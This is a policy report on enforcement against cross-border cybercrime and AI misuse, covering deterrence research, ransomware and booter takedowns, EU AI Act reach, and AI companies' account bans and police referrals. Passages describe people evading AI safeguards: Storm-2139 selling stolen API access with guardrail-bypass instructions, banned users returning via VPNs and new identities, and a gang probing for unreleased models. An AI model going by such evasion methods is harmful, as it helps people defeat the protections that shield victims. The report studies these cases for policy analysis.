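Research on deterrence distinguishes between the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. The evidence is strongest for certainty. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes from his reviews of the research that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Longer sentences seem to deter little additional crime. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but a careful study found no clear drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group, but imprisoning people for that long probably cost far more than it was worth. Doubling the sentence for AI-enabled fraud is therefore unlikely to reduce it much on its own.

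The evidence that faster punishment deters crime is weak. Empirical studies only occasionally include speed, according to *Classical deterrence theory revisited* by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues. NSI (2024), an American research firm, ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. But Nagin says that speed is hard to measure and that the theory is ambiguous, because people would rather pay a fine later, while someone who expects to go to prison may prefer to get it over with.

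One randomised experiment found that people paid overdue court fines when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even a short stay. The threat was both imminent and nearly certain, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from speed. The court also knew who these people were and where to find them, which is rarely true of a fraudster abroad.

Delay probably weakens deterrence mainly by making punishment less certain. While a request is pending, companies delete records, suspects move and investigators give up. An offender who believes police will never find him has little reason to care how long a trial would take.

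### How often police catch anyone

Nobody knows what share of cross-border cybercrime leads to an arrest. The available estimates count different things:

| Place and year | What counts as a success | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | An arrest, mostly for hacking | Complaints to the FBI's IC3 | 0.3% |
| United States, 2016, adjusted | The same | Estimated crimes, including unreported ones | 0.05% |
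| Germany, 2025, offender abroad or in an unknown place | Police identify a suspect | Recorded cybercrimes | 2.0% |
| Germany, 2025, offender in Germany | Police identify a suspect | Recorded cybercrimes | 31.4% |

The American estimates come from *To Catch a Hacker*, a paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way. They added up roughly 900 arrests by federal, state and local agencies and divided the total by the 298,728 complaints that IC3 received. For the lower estimate, they also assumed that only one victim in six reports the crime.

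This method probably makes enforcement look worse than it was. The arrests are mostly for hacking, but the complaints also cover many kinds of fraud. Eoyang and colleagues thought up to 193,700 of the complaints could credibly be called breaches or attempted breaches. Counting only those would raise the rate to almost 0.5 per cent. One arrested hacker may also be responsible for thousands of complaints. But an arrest doesn't always lead to a conviction. The calculation also doesn't separate offenders abroad from those in the United States.

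The German figures, from the *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime* of the BKA, Germany's federal police office, are newer and more complete. The BKA treats a case as solved once police have identified at least one suspect, even without an arrest. It blames the low rate for foreign cases partly on legal obstacles and uncooperative countries, which can stop police from identifying anyone even when they have promising leads. In 2024 the rate for foreign cases was 2.2 per cent, and the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said investigators needed to focus less on individual cases and more on criminal structures, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*.

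The gap between 2 and 31 per cent exaggerates the effect of the border. In the great majority of the "foreign" cases, police don't know where the offender was. Once they trace an offender to Germany, the case presumably counts as domestic, which moves solved cases out of the foreign group. Police identified a suspect in about 13 per cent of all recorded cybercrimes, foreign and domestic.

Better figures would require better records. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) reports that American agencies define cybercrime differently and that no single body collects all their data. Victims also often see no reason to report cybercrimes.

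### Takedowns of attack services

Police can also disrupt criminals without arresting them, by seizing the websites and servers they use. The best-studied examples are seizures of "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to knock another site or a home connection offline by flooding it with traffic (a DDoS attack). In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction. One booter was soon running again at a new address.

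A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first wave. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared weekly attack counts from four sources with the counts expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

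The first wave of seizures cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, but attacks recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the drop. The second wave had no clear effect. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave came back.

The operation still did lasting damage to some of these businesses. The other 23 booters never came back, and those that returned had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors on their new sites than on their old ones. But customers could go elsewhere, and the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters themselves reported, survived both waves.

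Discouraging customers may work better than closing sites. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, though the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The method suits teenagers who don't realise they are breaking the law, but not professional fraudsters, who already know they are.

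### Operations against ransomware groups

Ransomware groups lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Many also steal data and publish lists of victims who won't pay. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used these lists to follow 134 groups from February 2020 to March 2024 and see how they responded to 29 actions against them, mostly by police and other government bodies.

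In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had already stopped or changed its name. Of the 17 cases in which the group was still active, it stopped in seven, continued in eight and changed its name in two. The authorities were often late because their actions took so long to prepare:

| Action | Average time after the group first listed a victim |
|---|---|
| Seizing the group's website | 197 days |
| Arresting members | 399 days |
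| Imposing sanctions on members | 727 days |

Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Some of the seven groups that stopped might therefore have done so anyway, although police tend to pursue larger groups, which can last longer. The study can't show how many would have stopped without police action.

It also shows why counting active groups can mislead. The data end two weeks after Operation Cronos, an international operation against the LockBit gang in February 2024, and LockBit appears among the groups that continued. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, analyses a leaked LockBit database covering December 2024 to April 2025. Before the operation, 54 per cent of the victims whose systems the gang had compromised paid a ransom, compared with 11.5 per cent afterwards. LockBit was still attacking people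 but earning much less from it.

Police can't take credit for the whole drop. The figures for the earlier period come from the NCA, which helped run the operation, and may not be fully comparable with the leaked database. Victims of other gangs were also paying less often. According to data from the security firm Coveware, cited by the BKA, the share of companies worldwide that paid after a ransomware attack fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025. LockBit's drop was much steeper, so the operation probably did considerable harm to the gang.

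It did less for victims as a whole. Reported ransomware attacks in Germany rose by 10 per cent in 2025, and the BKA found that two other groups, Akira and SafePay, did the most to replace LockBit and other disrupted gangs. LockBit's software was still the fourth most common in German cases, although outsiders may have carried out some of those attacks, since a tool for building it leaked in 2022.

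### Are the people police arrest hard to replace?

Supporters of long investigations argue that a few people do most of the damage, so arresting them is worthwhile even years later. LockBit, a gang that rented its software to other hackers, fits this description. Only 10 of the 75 registered users in the leaked database received a ransom, and one payment made up 86 per cent of the total. Victims who paid had to wait for the gang's administrator to supply the tool that unlocked their files. Losing the administrator or one or two skilled hackers could therefore cost the gang most of its income.

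Arrests may also make criminals trust each other less. An NCA officer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) said that criminals had lost trust in some of the big ransomware platforms and now worked in smaller groups. These groups may be less efficient but also harder for police to find.

Distrust is hard to create deliberately. In *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026), 392 people traded imaginary goods online in small groups. Randomly replacing a fifth of the sellers' ratings had no effect on the market's efficiency, perhaps because buyers relied on sellers they had dealt with before. Making a fifth of deliveries fail cut efficiency by 70 per cent but the number of sales by only 18 per cent. It also gave the largest seller a bigger share of the market. The volunteers weren't criminals, but the result suggests that police would do better to make stolen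 card numbers or malware stop working than to post fake reviews.

The opposing view is that AI and ready-made tools make most offenders easy to replace. The Stimson Center reports that scam compounds need fewer specialists now that they can buy complete sets of fraud tools. Authorities had closed an estimated 200 compounds by early 2026, but operators moved elsewhere, including to East Africa and Sri Lanka. Lucente calls the dominant pattern displacement rather than disruption. Arrests can also fail to stop hackers. In 2021, police arrested six people linked to the ransomware group Cl0p who allegedly laundered its money. The group had listed 66 victims before the arrests and listed 464 afterward.

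Both sides can be right because they are mostly talking about different people. Arresting a caller who reads from an AI-written script probably achieves little beyond that one case, while arresting the person who recruits the callers and controls the money can achieve much more. The data from Meurs and colleagues are consistent with this, though the sample is tiny. Three of the four groups that faced both arrests and a website seizure stopped, compared with one of the three active groups that faced only arrests. The case for pursuing skilled hackers could still weaken if AI agents learn to break into networks as well as the hackers do.

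Researchers could test this by tracking similar criminal groups for a year after police make arrests, comparing groups that lost their organisers with groups that lost only callers or junior hackers. If organisers are scarce, the groups that lost them should earn much less for months, while the others recover within weeks. If AI has made organisers replaceable too, both kinds of group should recover equally fast, and sooner each year as the tools improve.

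The comparison would have to measure payments as well as attacks, since LockBit kept attacking while earning little. It would also need to cover rival groups, which may attack the victims instead. And police would have to record whether offenders used AI, which few forces do consistently.

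## Can a state enforce AI rules against a foreign company?

A state can usually enforce its AI rules against a foreign company that has staff, money or a large business in the country. If the company has none of these, a regulator can fine it but will probably never collect, so the regulator has to put pressure on the firms that help the company reach customers. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) rarely helps, because it exists for criminal cases and most AI rules are regulatory.

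### Why MLA rarely helps a regulator

Suppose country A wants to know why the company in D let someone clone the finance director's voice. A's police are investigating a fraudster and can request his records through MLA. But A's AI regulator is investigating the company, which may have broken a rule on safeguards without committing a crime.

Under the 2003 agreement on mutual legal assistance between the EU and the United States, a regulator can get help with an investigation if it aims to bring a criminal prosecution or refer the case to prosecutors. It cannot get help if it expects neither, as when it plans to end the case with a fine.

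Collecting the fine is just as hard. Courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and the model law that most American states use for recognising foreign money judgments leaves out fines. A customer in A who wins damages from the company may be able to collect them in D, but A's regulator can't collect its fine there.

The regulator's staff also can't inspect the model at the company's offices in D without D's consent, for the same reason that A's police can't search there. They can ask the company for remote access. If it refuses, they have to rely on whatever the company stands to lose in A.

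### What gives a regulator leverage

| What the company has in the country | What the regulator can do with it | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A legal representative | Serve documents and demand answers | The company may never appoint one |
| Staff or an office | Question employees and search the premises | The people and files that matter may be abroad |
| Money or property | Seize it to pay a fine | The company can keep its assets elsewhere |
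| Customers | Order the company to stop serving them | Small sites can return under a new name |
| A helpful regulator in its home country | Get information that only that regulator can demand | The home regulator may decline |

A state can get quick results from a foreign company by restricting its access to local customers. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes the authority wanted. A request for mutual legal assistance (MLA) would barely have passed its first legal review in that time.

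Cooperation between regulators works best in finance. Under a 2002 agreement, more than a hundred securities regulators obtain bank and trading records for each other. AI regulators have no equivalent agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission can use its investigative powers to help a foreign agency, but only against deception or practices similar to those American consumer law forbids, and it can decline.

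### Fining a company with no local presence

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos from the internet to build a face recognition service for police. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview hadn't shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

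Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. So far, it appears to have been right about enforcement. The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that European regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company. Regulators also couldn't threaten to shut Clearview out of the EU market, because it wasn't selling there.

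Britain's regulator had to spend years establishing that British law applied to Clearview. It fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, lost before a tribunal in 2023 and won on appeal in 2025.

Two responses remain. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case would make MLA and extradition possible, and might make the managers more careful about where they travel. But it would require proving a crime, which is harder than proving a breach of data protection rules.

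### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks.

The EU's AI Act requires a foreign company to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". Foreign providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, also need a representative,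 but makers of ordinary or banned apps don't.

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For general-purpose models, the Commission can now demand documents, test a model through an API or its source code, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU. It can fine a company that refuses access or otherwise breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore examine a model that runs in California without asking the American government, as long as the company would rather cooperate than lose its European customers.

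An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type, but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material.

The amendment also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had proposed putting the office in charge of any system a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including most leading chatbots. A foreign company would then deal with one regulator instead of 27.

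### The ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The ban on them, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is hard to enforce because many of the companies behind them are small, foreign and difficult to identify.

The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers general image generators and chatbots if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to make such images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the Act sets the limit at the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, and authorities would still have to find its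 owner and collect the money.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that the ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most relied on a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. In a test with a realistic photo, none of the ten rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

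The photo was AI-generated because the testers didn't want to use a real person's picture. The ban on non-consensual images doesn't cover images of people who don't exist, so the test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law. But it shows how hard it is to check a foreign site's safeguards from outside. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photos or legal permission to test the sites with real photos donated by volunteers.

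Only one of the ten sites appeared to be offline, and it was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One site is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that companies within reach of an EU authority obey while the others wait to see what happens.

Some of the authorities aren't ready. National regulators enforce the ban while the AI Office coordinates (Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026)). Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act. Austria still hadn't named an authority on the day the ban began, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Die Grünen, a party that campaigned for the ban. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke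 från i dag* (2026)).

Action against the companies that the sites depend on is more promising. Mantzarlis found that the sites use services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for a platform behind one of the sites. All three companies have offices and customers in the EU. The Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop the spread of such tools. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose going further by giving app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve. They point out that the EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply to the largest ones, while most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites.

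The objection to such a duty is that companies will drop lawful customers to be safe. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies raised concerns about some of them. A duty to cut off only the sites a regulator has named would make this less likely than a general duty to look for offenders, but it would be slower.

Open-weight models limit what enforcement can achieve. At least two of the sites sent users' photos to a model they called Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Köver notes that under the new rules, someone who removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result. That is fair to the original developer, but it means regulators have to find an anonymous site owner.

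### The French investigation of X and Grok

France has tried criminal law, which does allow it to request MLA. Paris prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's social media platform X and its chatbot Grok. In July 2025 they asked X for access to its recommendation system and data on users' posts. The investigation first covered suspected manipulation of algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and later grew to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by Grok, as well as suspected complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images.

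In February 2026 the prosecutors searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to answer questions on 20 April. On 17 April the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles MLA requests, refused in writing to help. The office wrote that France was using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", according to Reuters, which cited a Wall Street Journal report on the letter. The refusal covered several requests, including one for help interviewing Musk and X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026).

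The Paris prosecutors said they knew nothing of the letter and stressed their independence (CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026)). Musk did not appear on 20 April, and the prosecutors said only that they had "taken note" (Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026)).

Without American help, France can still use what it found in Paris, question X's staff there and even try people in their absence. But the records of who decided what about Grok are probably in the United States, and France can't arrest anyone there. In 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Lawfare saw no real chance of Musk being arrested that way, partly because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the American government's support.

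### Was the refusal justified?

The argument for refusing rests on the principle behind dual criminality, that a state should not have to help punish conduct it does not consider a crime. Denying the Holocaust, for example, is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States. The US Supreme Court has also treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. A country that helps enforce foreign speech laws against unpopular companies will find it harder to refuse when an authoritarian government asks for a critic's messages. MLA treaties let a state refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or other essential interests.

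France also has a sovereignty argument. X chose to do business in France, and prosecutors said they aimed to make it follow French law there. If a company's home government can shield it from that law, the company will operate under different rules from its French competitors.

The free-speech argument is also much stronger for some of the suspected crimes than for others. American law doesn't protect child sexual abuse images, and the Take It Down Act covers published sexual deepfakes. The Justice Department could have refused help on Holocaust denial and the recommendation system while considering the requests about abuse images separately. Instead it rejected everything, which shielded conduct that the United States itself punishes.

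The department's other cases suggest that more than free speech may be involved. In July it intervened on the side of Musk's AI company xAI in a lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines at a data centre, which has nothing to do with speech (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In August it also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), though that could reflect a consistent view of the First Amendment.

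A home government has less power to protect a company that has a business in the regulator's territory. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's rules for online platforms, without needing American help. X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the United States applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The department could refuse to help in the French case, but it has to persuade European judges to annul this decision.

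### What the Manchester Compact could shorten

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

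G20 agreements are political promises and not treaties, so the Compact would have no legal force of its own. Its effect would depend on which steps it persuaded countries to change:

| Step | What an agreement could do | Is it among the Compact's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of an incident | Have developers tell several governments at once | Yes |
| Checking a model's safeguards | Let one country rely on another's tests | Partly, through independent checks |
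| Finding the right office abroad | Set up contact points for AI cases | No |
| Meeting dual criminality | Commit countries to similar offences and sentences | No |
| Getting a court order for private data | Very little | No |
| Overcoming a political refusal | Very little | No |
| Collecting a fine abroad | Nothing without a treaty on foreign penalties | No |

Incident reports could save the most time. If the company in D had to tell governments within days of learning that criminals were using its voice-cloning service against finance departments, A could warn firms before the criminals called the clerk. A fixed deadline would matter because "quick" is vague. Britain's planned cybersecurity law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the Compact could copy that for AI developers.

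Shared offences would help most with sexual deepfakes and less with fraud, which countries already agree is a crime. Contact points would save days in ordinary cases. Neither would have changed the outcome in the French case, where the request reached the right office and the United States had laws against part of the conduct.

Even a modest agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20's most recent statement on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity and growth. Britain is also asking other countries for commitments before passing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

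Companies have moved faster than governments. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI development in early December. Such pledges can get information to governments without a treaty, but regulators can already reach the companies that sign them, and the owner of an offshore nudification site has no reason to sign.

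## Who can stop misuse of a frontier model sooner than a court?

An AI company can close an account within minutes of deciding to, and a government can get a whole model taken offline within a day. Neither needs the consent of the country where the user lives. But bans often come after the harm, many banned users return, and people who lose access usually have fewer rights than a defendant in court.

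These are the main ways to stop misuse of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time:

| Step | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The AI company | At once, after it notices | The user's own prompts and account data | To the company |
| Unprompted report to police | The AI company | Days or longer | Signs of planned violence | None beforehand |
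| Seizure of web domains in a civil suit | A judge | Days after the company files | The company's sworn account | The defendants can contest it later |
| Sanctions | A government department | At once, but often years into the crimes | An official file, partly secret | To the department, then a court |
| Seizure of servers | Authorities where the servers are | Days to months | Evidence of a crime | To a court there |
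| Staged release | The AI company | Before any crime | Its tests of the model | None |
| Export controls | A government department | The same day | A national security judgement | Very little |

### What a ban can prevent

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from detection software, its own staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the account, try to identify who is behind it and ban it. They can read prompts that a prosecutor in A might wait ten months to get. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The analysis included only cases with enough detail to study.

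How much an account ban prevents depends on when the offender needs the model. Propagandists need it early, to write their material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that the company traced to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic removed the network's account before they built a real audience.

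Fraudsters often use the model while talking to victims, so the harm has begun before anyone can detect it. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which chatted with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so only someone who could see the whole operation could detect the deception.

A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a fraud network in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets by the time OpenAI banned its accounts, and that its messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. The fraudsters wrote messages using OpenAI's service and sent them over WhatsApp, so each company could see part of the operation. Companies can exchange such warnings without a formal request between states.

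Banning an account doesn't undo what the user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system still works because it runs on the service's own computers with a different model.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases for its report, not typical ones, so readers can't tell from them what share of its bans came in time.

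### Banned users who come back

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. In another case, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it says Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

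OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, returned. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but two groups it banned in 2026 had used VPNs to get around this, according to its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

Stolen access is even harder to deal with. A French-speaking activist used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties and related organisations for a month, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief only until he finds another, and may also interrupt the owner's business.

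### When a company goes to the police

American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports to police in many countries. OpenAI sent the clearing house 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

Reports about violence are mostly voluntary and much rarer. OpenAI made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many of the reports concerned users abroad or proved correct. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

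In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Canada. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but didn't tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people and then herself in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company would report the first account if it were discovered today. Under OpenAI's new criteria, a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to report an account. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which would let it warn them without going through a central authority. An earlier report would have given police about eight months' notice, but it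 might not have given them grounds to detain her.

In Florida, a report from OpenAI to the FBI led to an arrest. A man who had been telling ChatGPT about a breakup began to describe plans to kill his former girlfriend. In May 2026 federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). AppSo (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reported that he was arrested about six days later. Officers also had threats he had sent directly to the woman. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. It is unclear how soon after his first threat OpenAI contacted the FBI.

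This route does less for fraud victims. Without a legal order, OpenAI gives police a user's data only in emergencies that put someone at risk of death or serious injury, so ordinary fraud doesn't qualify. OpenAI shared signs of the Cambodian fraud with the authorities, but a prosecutor would normally still need an order to get the conversations.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

A company can also ask a civil court for help against people it can't identify. In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using stolen API keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, according to TechTarget. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, sold access to the hacked accounts along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025).

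| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovered the stolen keys |
| December 2024 | It sued unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, under seal |
| Mid-January 2025 | The court unsealed the case |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft named four defendants |

The court let Microsoft seize web domains the group used. Abidi reported that Microsoft wanted them partly to gather evidence about the members and how they made money. Suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The four people Microsoft named lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft had also identified two suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases, The Record reported.

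Microsoft took about seven months to trace stolen keys to named suspects in four countries, without asking any of those countries' governments for evidence. The evidence only had to satisfy a civil court, and much of it was on Microsoft's own systems. But a civil suit can't put anyone in prison, and a Virginia judgment has little effect on a defendant in Iran. For arrests, Microsoft had to refer the suspects to the police, who have to use the slower channels.

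The domain seizure also shows how one-sided an urgent civil case can be. The judge acts on the plaintiff's account before the defendants know about the case, because a warning would let them move the site. They can contest the order afterwards, but from abroad they would have to hire an American lawyer and might reveal who they are.

### Sanctions and server seizures

Sanctions bar a country's people and companies from dealing with a particular person or organization. The US Treasury can impose them without a trial or the consent of the target's country. In May 2025 it sanctioned Funnull, a company in the Philippines that it accused of supplying web addresses and hosting to cryptocurrency investment frauds. American victims had reported losing more than $200 million to websites linked to Funnull. An American AI or cloud company that knowingly serves a sanctioned customer breaks the law, so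 sanctions can close many accounts at once.

Sanctions work poorly against someone who uses false names, and they often come late. In the study of ransomware groups described earlier, sanctions came about two years after a group first listed a victim. The Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex kept operating for almost three years after the Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022. In March 2025 American authorities seized its web domains, and German and Finnish authorities seized servers. Customers moved to a successor called Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August.

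The Garantex case also shows that a government can rarely seize servers without help from other governments, because the servers are often in another country. Domains ending in ".com" are easier for the United States to seize, because an American company runs the registry for all of them, wherever the site's owner lives.

Appeals against sanctions are slow. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, in August 2022. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

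### Identity checks and staged release

Companies can also control who gets access. Anthropic may require users to prove their identity if it sees signs that they are reselling Claude or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail. This makes it harder to open thousands of accounts, but criminals can evade identity checks. One Russian-speaking gang that Anthropic investigated used software to pass automated checks on exchanges and marketplaces. It also lured people into completing genuine checks, then took over their verified sessions.

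In a staged release, a company first gives a new model to a small group. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals had anything similar. Epoch AI, a research group, judged the model's ability to exploit flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear how much the model helped to find them.

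Criminals do not seem to have gained access to the restricted models so far. The same Russian-speaking gang tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but never got in. But each organisation that receives early access is another place where thieves can look for it.

The company alone decides who gets early access to the model. A hospital without early access can't appeal, but it still benefits if the makers of its software have access and fix the flaws in that software.

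### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

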